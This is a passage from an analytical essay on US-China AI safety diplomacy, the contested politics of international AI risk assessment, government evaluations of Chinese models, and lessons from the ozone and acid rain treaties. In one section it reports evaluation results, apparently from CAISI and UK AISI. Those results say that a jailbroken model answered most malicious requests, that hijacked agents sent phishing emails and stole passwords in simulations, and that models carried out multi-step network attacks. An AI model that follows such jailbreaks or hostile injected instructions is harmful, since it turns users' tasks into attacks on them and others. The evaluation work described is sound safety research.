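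Supporters have a good answer for testing methods, because American engineers can try a test that Chinese engineers recommend and find out whether it works. Incidents are harder because either side can keep quiet about them. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, suggested at the October event that the two sides begin with "selective sharing" of a few incidents, including ones already in the news, before negotiating what each must disclose. Each government could also check the other's accounts of public incidents against known facts before relying on its accounts of secret ones.

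More seriously, parallel action covers only what each government would do anyway. It can't deliver measures that make sense for either country only if both take them, such as delaying the release of a powerful model. Those would require commitments from both countries and ways to check that they are kept. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that limits on releases might follow once trust has grown. Xiao's own institution, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, is cautious about how soon that could happen. It describes verification and a lack of strategic trust as continuing obstacles, particularly on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons.

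### The channel may close when relations sour

Experience with earlier hotlines is discouraging. As Karson and Koh recount, Chinese officials did not answer calls after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after a Chinese and an American aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. They also left the military line unused during the disputes over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023.

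Karson and Koh hope to avoid this by using civilian hosts and by using the channel regularly between emergencies, so that the people at each end know one another. Godek and Elmgren cite the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea as evidence that a dialogue can last if it is narrow and both sides find it useful. China cancelled those talks too after Pelosi's visit, but they resumed in 2024. This suggests that a narrow channel can recover after a crisis, but to be useful during one it would have to stay open.

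AI incidents may give governments a stronger reason to answer a call. In 1999 and 2001 Beijing already knew what had happened, and silence was a way to show anger. In the power company example, the caller would have information that the Chinese engineers badly needed. But an official who believed the intrusion was an attack might see no point in listening to the attacker's explanation.

Secrecy makes this problem worse. It lets an official withdraw an offer quietly, but it also lets a government quietly abandon the talks. Sheehan hoped that the November round would turn the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue". A published timetable might at least make a missed meeting embarrassing, but the two governments announced the November round in advance and still haven't confirmed that they held it.

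## The view that formal assessment threatens national interests

Supporters of a shared assessment and of private exchange both assume that governments gain from studying AI's dangers together. The US government doubts this, because an authoritative warning could lead to limits that hurt the leading country most. China, Pakistan and some other countries fear instead that richer states will cite safety findings as a reason to deny them technology. The US and these countries all suspect that whoever defines dangerous AI will decide whose products governments restrict.

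### Washington's objections

When the UN General Assembly voted on the UN Panel's members in February 2026, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected first on grounds of sovereignty. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), she wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try "to regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition in this century. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also quotes her as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel anyway, as did Russia and China.

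Taken literally, the objection doesn't apply to the Panel, which can't regulate anything and whose mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. It is also odd to tell the UN to stick to peace and security when the Assembly had barred the Panel from assessing military AI, the part of the subject most relevant to both.

A stronger version of the American case concerns how other governments could use the Panel's findings. If the Panel concluded that models above a certain level of ability were unsafe to release, the United States could ignore this at home. But the European Union could write the same level into its rules, and American companies would have to comply to sell there. Most countries that voted for the Panel build no frontier models, so they would lose little from such a limit, and some would benefit if the leaders slowed down. If the warning later proved wrong, the United States might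 not recover the lead it had given up.

The argument is about who assesses AI, since Washington does so itself. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order rejects compulsory licensing. Such access would let American officials learn about a danger without giving foreign governments any say in the response.

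The United States also declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which is not a UN project, so objections to the UN do not explain the decision. Bengio confirmed the refusal when the report appeared, saying that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which had been named in the 2025 edition, gave no public explanation. Officials may have disliked the content, or they may have been avoiding international commitments, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. Commenting without signing lets a government try to influence the text and still disown it.

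The United States refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vance said he had not come to discuss AI safety. He did talk about some dangers, accusing authoritarian regimes of misusing AI for military intelligence and propaganda, according to AL24 News' *China Warns Against 'Ideological Lines' in AI Development Amid US Criticism*. The dangers he described came from rival governments, whereas Bengio's report, which the summit had just received, dealt with risks from the technology itself, whoever builds it.

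### Trump's comparison with climate change

Trump took the American position further at the UN in September 2026. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He argued that whoever masters the technology first will win, and said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution.

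He also attacked the people giving the warnings, saying they were the same people who had claimed that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Kovac points out that he is wrong to call climate change a hoax. The 12-year figure probably comes from news coverage of a 2018 IPCC report, which found that emissions would have to fall sharply by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C. The report did not predict that everyone would die. The slogan illustrates a difficulty for any government that sponsors an assessment, since scientists who word their findings carefully still cannot control the version that reaches voters.

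The leading American companies do not all share Trump's view of their interests. Ten days before the speech, Amodei had published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown. The support from Amodei, Altman and Musk counts against the claim that outside scrutiny would ruin American companies, but it doesn't refute the claim, because large companies can afford extensive testing more easily than their smaller competitors and might gain from a rule that requires it.

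Neither the United States nor China supported the binding safety measures that more than 20 leaders, most of them European, called for before the Assembly met.

### What China might gain from talks

Some American politicians apply a similar argument to the talks with Beijing. After Trump's visit in May, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he did not trust China as a partner and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Opinion did not divide by party, as another Democrat, Andy Kim, was open to talks but wanted details, and the Republican James Lankford supported them.

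Hacking tests illustrate Blumenthal's worry. Two governments would have to compare tests to agree on how dangerous a model is, and a developer can learn from a good test which skills to train. If the American side shared its hacking tasks, Chinese companies could train their models on them. Those models' later scores would then be a less reliable measure of their abilities, and the models might also become better at hacking.

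Talks might also delay the United States. American government testers estimate that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months. If Washington held back new models for four months during an assessment, and Chinese companies kept working, the lead would shrink to about four months. If both countries waited, the lead might not shrink. The argument therefore depends on expecting China to cheat or to use the pause better, perhaps by making more of its own chips.

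Chinese commentators suspect the reverse. Asia Times (2026) quotes a July commentary in the state-owned Global Times, which argued that Washington no longer hoped to defeat China outright and was prolonging the contest to keep its advantage for as long as possible. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, thought the United States wanted talks to promote global rules that would permanently disadvantage other countries. The same delay cannot both preserve and erode the American lead, so at least one side has misjudged who would benefit, and they could not learn which from an assessment of AI's dangers.

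### The fear of losing access to technology

Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should not let safety measures become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as veiled criticism of American chip export controls, or of any rules that would favour a few leading models over openly available ones.

The objection is strongest for countries that buy AI rather than build it. A panel might find that publishing capable models for anyone to download is dangerous because nobody can recall a copy once it is out, and it might well be right. But if governments responded by banning such releases, a hospital in Lahore that ran a free Chinese model on its own computers would have to pay an American company for access, which the US government could cut off in a dispute. Scientists who assessed only the danger of release would not have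 considered this harm to the hospital.

China makes the same case and has more at stake commercially, since it supplies many of these models. In February 2025, its foreign ministry replied to Vance by calling for open-source AI that would spread the benefits among countries, and objected to drawing ideological lines and "overstretching" the concept of national security (Global Times). The ministry repeated the complaint about national security the next month, after reports that US Commerce Department bureaus had banned a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on government devices (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce noted that nearly 200 American startups had urged their government not to cut them off from Chinese open models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

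The history of chip controls supports this argument less than its advocates suggest. The United States stopped exports of the most advanced Nvidia chips to China in October 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit and well before either international assessment existed. Washington justified the controls on national security grounds and did not need a panel's backing. An assessment could still make it easier to withhold technology, by giving other exporting countries a reason to adopt similar controls or by making an existing restriction look less self-interested.

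Beijing also supports some assessments. It voted for the UN Panel and asked it to make capacity-building a core issue. When British cybersecurity officials judged that China would very probably often use AI for hacking by 2028, the Chinese foreign ministry accused Britain of using the old issue of cyberattacks to suppress China's AI. The ministry wanted countries to write new rules on such risks at the UN, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). China thus trusts a body in which it has many allies and distrusts rival governments' findings. The United States distrusts the UN and prefers its own institute for much the same reason.

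Ireland raised a milder objection in 2024, when its representative dissented from the interim edition of Bengio's report as too negative. Unlike Pakistan, Ireland faced no threat of being cut off from chips, but its complaint concerns the same power to select what a report covers. If scientists give forty pages to hazards and five to benefits, they can make restriction look like the only sensible policy even when every sentence is true. Bengio's team could answer that governments had commissioned a report on safety, in which case a reader who wants to weigh risks against benefits would need a second report.

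### How the choice of tests decides who looks dangerous

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. These are tests by one government rather than international assessments, but they show in detail how much an evaluation's findings depend on what the evaluators choose to measure.

The issue was political before the testing began. In August 2025 Senator Young's office (2025) released a letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to look for hidden backdoors in Chinese open models, and for cases in which the models had passed American data to the Chinese military. The letter also asked how he would use CAISI. Trump's AI plan had separately directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition.

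In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow hostile instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the diverted agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. CAISI did not mention a backdoor in its key findings.

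Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Congressman Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Some Commerce Department staff had reportedly been under such a ban for months, so in this case the evidence helped to extend an existing restriction.

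One of CAISI's measures would be hard to defend to a neutral audience. Its test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, includes a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. CAISI (2025) found that the score was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Censorship matters to people who rely on a model for news. But CAISI reported no equivalent score for the American government's talking points, and a Chinese institute could easily design one.

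Other choices are more technical. To estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind American models, CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI fitted these values to the results and converted capability to a points scale, on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds on a given task about 12 times as good. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

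The eight-month gap depends on the mix of tests. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 solved 32% of the hacking tasks, against 71% for GPT-5.5, but scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests, against 96% to 100% for GPT-5.5. On mathematics alone, the two countries would have looked nearly equal. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model was about two months behind.

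CAISI did take precautions against bias. It settled on its tests before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for errors. It also reported a result that Lutnick would not have wanted, that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the comparable American model on five of seven tests. In the 2025 evaluation, an American model had been 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best. Politics influenced the choice of questions, but CAISI was still willing to publish unwelcome answers. Keeping some tests private prevents DeepSeek from training its models to pass them, but it remains a problem because DeepSeek can't check CAISI's results on those tests.

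### Britain's and America's joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models in one exercise were given access to a simulated company network and asked to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another exercise contained 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, software inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on those tasks, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

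The Kimi K3 and DeepSeek results give opposite answers about which country's models are more dangerous:

| What the testers measured | Chinese model | American models | Which looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | Kimi K3: 17 | Most capable: 28.5 | American |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | Kimi K3: 0 | Most capable: 20 on average | American |
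| Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | 8% | Chinese |
| Likelihood that an agent obeys hostile instructions | DeepSeek R1-0528: 12 times the American rate | – | Chinese |

A government would restrict American products first if it defined dangerous AI by what a model can do, and Chinese products first if it based the definition on how easily a criminal can misuse a model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, whereas the testers had to switch off safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

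Both definitions are defensible, and an official could combine them by asking how much damage a criminal could do with the version available to the public. The joint test only partly answers that question. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes break into a small, weakly protected network. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The comparison was also soon out of date. In December, UK AISI found that a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's tightly restricted Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it refused none of the testers' hacking tasks, so it would look dangerous by either definition.

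### How Beijing responded

On 23 July, the day the two institutes published their results, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded to a separate American accusation, made by Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had secretly copied Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. Lin said China opposed turning technology and trade into political tools, according to Phoenix TV's *美方指控中国人工智能企业抄袭，外交部回应* (2026).

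Four days later China's Ministry of Commerce responded more fully to the charge of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The ministry said the Americans had no evidence, that American companies distilled Chinese models too, and that threatening sanctions was "hegemonic behavior". It also said that some Chinese models already led the world and that very little time separated Chinese releases from American ones. That claim is hard to reconcile with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, but the ministry neither mentioned the estimate nor offered a measurement of its own.

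The exchange happened again in September, when the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Associated Press (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, rejected the accusations but said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

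None of these replies disputes a test score. Beijing had little reason to argue about jailbreak rates while American officials were threatening sanctions, because a technical answer would have implied that the tests were a fair basis for sanctions. The Americans kept linking evidence to restrictions. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese company whose products Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. The committee warned that Chinese models were becoming more capable and that ordinary evaluations might miss some of their risks, in which case a Chinese company could not clear its model by passing the tests.

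### Wider scope and balanced membership

Supporters of international assessment have two main replies, one of which is to widen its scope so that the same scientists examine benefits and unequal access as well as danger. The UN Panel already does this. When a panel describes what countries lose by being denied access, it is harder for an exporter to present the denial as harmless.

But a wider scope strengthens Washington's objection, because a panel that also covers jobs, farming and human rights looks more like an attempt to govern the whole technology. GCSP's article describes a plan by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, that would instead confine international rules to cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. The rules would apply to models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and have abilities well beyond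 those of earlier models. This narrower scope might reassure an American official who fears a general regulator, but it would do less for Pakistan, which wants the agenda to include access to the technology. The threshold would also favour companies that reach high ability with less computation, as some Chinese companies have allegedly done through distillation.

The other reply is that the panel's membership can be balanced. The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had asked for a transparent selection based on merit, with members from different regions and academic fields. Mexico praised the selected panel for including experts from countries at different levels of technological development. Balance helps because a member from Kenya or Brazil may ask how a proposed restriction would affect countries that import AI, and the rest of the panel then has to address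 the question.

It is less clear what counts as a balanced panel. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) lists 12 Europeans among the 40 members, including a Russian and a Turk, but only two Americans. An American official could reasonably find that strange, since so much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. But if seats were allocated by computing power, the country whose products the panel examined most would control the assessment. The two American members also cannot take instructions from the US government, so they may bring American expertise without protecting American interests.

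Neither reply settles which tests to use. Two rival governments could each propose half the tests and apply all of them to both countries' models. Washington might propose measuring resistance to jailbreaks, Beijing might propose measuring success at hacking, and each would have to publish a result it disliked. That would be fairer than CAISI's evaluations, in which one side chose all the tests. The governments would still have to decide what score justifies a restriction, and by then each would know which companies' products the restriction would affect.

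## Do agreed facts change what states do?

Scientific evidence has changed how governments deal with shared dangers, but only under certain conditions. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before scientists had proved that anyone was damaging it. They have cut greenhouse gases by less than their own goals require, although the evidence for global warming has grown stronger for decades. Some scholars conclude that costs and interests influence governments much more than science does. Game theorists add that governments' actions also depend heavily on how precisely scientists can say where a danger begins.

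### A game about avoiding catastrophe

In a hypothetical case, four countries release a pollutant. A catastrophe will cost each of them $20 billion unless together they remove enough of the pollutant. Each unit they remove costs $1 billion, and scientists have established that removing 40 units is enough.

If every country removes 10 units, all four are safe and each has spent $10 billion. None of them gains by dropping out, because the other three would remove only 30 units, and the country that dropped out would save $10 billion but lose $20 billion in the catastrophe. Each country should therefore pay if it expects the others to pay. If it expects them not to, it should keep its money, because removing all 40 units alone would cost it twice as much as the catastrophe.

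The countries therefore need to trust one another more than they need to be generous, and a treaty can build that trust. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) describes nature as the enforcer of such an agreement, because a country that cheats brings the catastrophe on itself.

Now imagine that the scientists know less. They can say only that the danger point lies between 20 and 60 units, with every value equally likely. The average is still 40, but complete safety requires 60 units, or 15 from each country. If three countries pay their share and the fourth pays nothing, the total is 45. The chance that this is enough is

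(45 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 62.5%

The fourth country has a 37.5% chance of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $7.5 billion. Its share would cost $15 billion, so it keeps its money. If the other three reason the same way, nobody pays and the catastrophe is certain, although each country would have been better off spending $15 billion than losing $20 billion. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

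Whether it is worth it for a country to pay for one more unit depends on the width of the range, because each unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one divided by that width. Suppose a unit costs the country $1 billion. When the range is 40 units wide, the unit lowers the chance by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $0.5 billion to the country. When the range is 10 units wide, the reduction is 10 points, worth $2 billion. The country breaks even at a width of 20 units.

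| Where the danger point lies | Each country's share of complete safety | Expected loss if one country pays nothing and the rest pay their share | Best choice if the rest pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 units | $10 billion | $20 billion | Pay |
| Between 35 and 45 | $11.25 billion | $20 billion | Pay |
| Between 20 and 60 | $15 billion | $7.5 billion | Don't pay |

All four countries accept the same facts in every row of the table. They fail in the last row because those facts are too vague to make any one country's effort worthwhile. Better science could make matters worse. If the countries had wrongly believed that the danger point was exactly 40, they would have removed 40 units and had an even chance of escaping, whereas an honest assessment that corrected them would leave them with no chance.

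Doubt about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. If the catastrophe is equally likely to cost each country $10 billion or $30 billion, the expected loss is still $20 billion, and a government that decides by expected loss makes the same choice as it would if it knew the loss would be $20 billion.

### What happened when people played it

Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, and his colleague Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning on students who played for real money. Their first study, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that groups coped well with uncertainty about how much a catastrophe would cost them, but cooperation collapsed when the players did not know the threshold that would trigger it.

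In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how wide the uncertainty about a tipping point must be before cooperation collapses. They had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. Each player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each player in the group 5 cents. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost €15, taken from a separate fund of €20 if necessary.

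In some groups the danger point was exactly 150 chips. In others, a computerised spinning wheel picked it at random from a range centred on 150, after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. An expensive chip cost its buyer 95 cents after 5 cents came back, so the break-even width of the range was 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore expected groups to succeed when the range was 10 chips wide and fail when it was 20.

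| Danger point, in chips | Groups that were sure to avoid catastrophe, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145 to 155 range still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With a range only 10 chips wider, every group was certain to fail. The players had talked, in a limited way, and had seen each other's pledges, but they kept their word much less often as the range widened. This is discouraging for diplomats who hope that friendly talks will make up for vague evidence.

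The players were students who played once for small sums, with equal resources and no treaty to hold them to their pledges. States bargain for decades and can punish one another. But nobody in the experiment disputed the facts, which was an advantage over any real negotiation. The players knew the exact odds and had no reason to suspect the experimenters of favouring a rival, so disagreement about the evidence can't explain why they failed.

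In a real negotiation, scientists would probably narrow the range while talks were under way. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player started with $40 and could give up to $4 a round. If the group's total contributions fell short of the danger point, players lost 90% of their remaining money.

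When players knew that the danger point was $120, nine out of ten groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, three out of ten reached $120. Other groups began with that wide range and received an unexpected warning in the sixth round that narrowed it. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 hardly helped, and four out of ten groups reached $120. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 clearly raised contributions, and seven out of ten reached $120. With only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from three groups to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the groups with the more precise warning gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe, though it would have cost just $22 a player.

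So late evidence, if precise enough, can rescue a group that has started badly. Even a vague warning does some good. Hurlstone and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people who faced an uncertain danger point gave more than people who faced none.

### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of science leading to agreement. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and apparently harmless chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and many other products. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina had proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer.

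When diplomats met in Montreal thirteen years later, this was still a theory. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate how little had been proved. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and computer models predicted none for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions. The available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed that it had fallen. British scientists had reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, but most scientists considered this "ozone hole" an anomaly that might have natural causes.

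Governments did have a shared forecast. About 150 scientists of various nationalities had worked for more than a year on an assessment of nearly 1,100 pages, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. Benedick calls a commonly accepted body of data and analysis the "prerequisite" for a political solution. His account supports the view that a shared assessment should come first, provided that the assessment can describe an agreed risk rather than established damage.

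In March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, an international review called the Ozone Trends Panel found that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had declined by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and related chemicals were to blame. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the loss. The treaty required regular expert reviews, and the first of these, in 1989, found the original cuts inadequate. The parties went on to expand the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90 and replaced the planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. This tightening is better evidence that facts moved governments than the signing of the treaty is, because it came after the panel's findings and the signing came before them.

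Ozone also had a danger point, but nobody knew where it was until countries had crossed it. Chlorine over Antarctica rose from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect, and then ozone collapsed. Scientists concluded that the hole would not heal until chlorine fell back to 2 parts per billion or less, which gave later negotiators a definite target.

### The case for costs and interests

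The legal scholar Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues instead that the treaty's success depended largely on the United States, which acted on a calculation of its own costs and benefits.

The White House made such a calculation in the spring of 1987, when officials in Ronald Reagan's administration were fighting over the treaty. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted deep cuts, while the interior secretary and the budget office, among others, opposed them and questioned the science. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) published the declassified study, in which Reagan's economic advisers estimated that freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20% would avoid about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. They estimated that a further cut of 30% would save another 78,700 lives, and it also appeared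 worthwhile.

On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't "have the answers". Within a week he had approved every option the State Department wanted. The National Security Archive regards the change as something of a mystery. It credits both the study and Secretary of State George Shultz, and notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the conservatives in the administration.

Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from the cuts even if no other country had made them, because the benefits were so large. If so, the Montreal Protocol was not a prisoners' dilemma for the Americans, and cooperation was much easier than in the game with an uncertain danger point.

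Industry's behaviour also fits his account. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed an international freeze, though the science had not persuaded its managers. In 1987 its representatives were still telling Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. But American companies had made progress on substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and a worldwide limit would stop foreign competitors from taking over the market. The British government, which had a large CFC exporter to protect, resisted controls and stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had discovered the ozone hole. American chemical manufacturers paid for it instead because they wanted the question settled either way.

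This is good evidence that interests mattered, but science mattered too. Reagan's economists needed scientists' estimates of how much ozone CFCs would destroy and how many cancers would follow before they could count 992,900 deaths. Facts changed American policy by changing what the US government thought was in its interest, much as Haas's theory of expert communities would predict. They had much less influence in London, where the government expected its own costs to be higher.

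Evidence about costs mattered too, but the order of events suggests that assessment need not come first. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two 1979 studies of how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs. The Rand Corporation concluded that the largest reduction possible at any price was 25%, and the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that it was 50%. Companies held most of the knowledge and had no reason to help regulators restrict them.

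The 1987 Montreal Protocol required cuts in CFCs, so firms that used them now had a reason to find out how to use less. When the parties set up a technology panel late in 1988, its organisers recruited engineers mainly from those firms and divided them into groups for uses such as refrigerants, solvents and foams. CFC producers could not join until 1990 because negotiators didn't trust them. The organisers brought together engineers who understood each other's work but whose employers favoured different solutions, so that they could challenge each other's exaggerated claims. The panel repeatedly found that countries could make cuts faster than expected, and it was usually right or slightly too cautious. In this case a modest commitment led to a better assessment, which then made deeper commitments possible.

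The treaty's restrictions on trade in CFCs with countries outside it also helped. Barrett and Dannenberg cite them as a good substitute for the fear of a known danger point. The treaty also led to a fund that helped poorer countries pay for the change, which gave governments with less to gain a reason to join.

### Acid rain: a model at the negotiating table

Sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories drifts across borders and falls as acid rain. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions or exports by at least 30% by 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that they did this without any model linking emissions, damage and costs. The 30% figure was a convenient round number that had little to do with how much acid a Swedish lake or a German forest could tolerate.

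For the next sulphur protocol, signed in 1994, scientists offered a different basis, the critical load. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines this as the highest yearly amount of a pollutant that an ecosystem can receive without likely long-term harm. It varies greatly with the soil. Researchers mapped critical loads across Europe so that each government could see where acid rain exceeded them.

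RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, connected those maps to policy. Suppose a lake district can absorb 5 units of sulphur a year but receives 10, 6 from country A and 4 from country B. If both countries cut by 30%, the lakes still receive 7 units, which is too much. If both cut by half, the lakes are safe. If keeping one unit out of the lakes costs A $1 million and B $3 million, cutting by half costs A $3 million and B $6 million, or $9 million in all. The cheapest solution is for A to remove all 5 units for $5 million. Modellers ran RAINS in what IIASA calls "optimization mode" to search for solutions of this kind across the whole continent.

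The calculated plan saves $4 million, but A pays $2 million more than before while B pays nothing. A can accept that the model is correct and still refuse the plan unless B shares the cost. So RAINS gave negotiators a common starting point, but they still had to bargain.

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* calls RAINS the first computer model placed at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, and claims that a later treaty on several pollutants could not have been negotiated without something like it. But IIASA is praising its own work, and European governments agreed to the 1985 sulphur protocol without a model. The more defensible claim is that RAINS and the maps changed what governments agreed to, from the same cut for everyone to cuts that depended on where the damage occurred.

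Communist governments also fell across eastern Europe between 1985 and 1994, and much of the region's heavy industry closed, which reduced emissions for reasons unrelated to lakes or forests.

*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) predicts how governments will behave in such talks from how much environmental damage a country faces and how much it would cost to reduce emissions. Countries with high damage and low costs should push for strict rules, and countries with low damage and high costs should try to delay them. The predictions largely held for ozone. For the sulphur talks of the 1980s and early 1990s, they worked well only for the countries expected to push. Most of the others did little, whatever their costs and damage.

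Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also describe the clearest case of a fact changing a government's policy. West Germany reversed its position on acid rain in the early 1980s when Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered. The cost of cutting emissions had not fallen, and no other country had offered West Germany anything. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta now say that damage prompts action once science has made decision makers aware of the risk.

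### Climate: stronger evidence and weak cuts

In both ozone depletion and climate change, long-lived gases from many countries cause worldwide harm, and no country can solve the problem alone. If agreement on the science were enough to make governments act, we would expect them to have acted on both.

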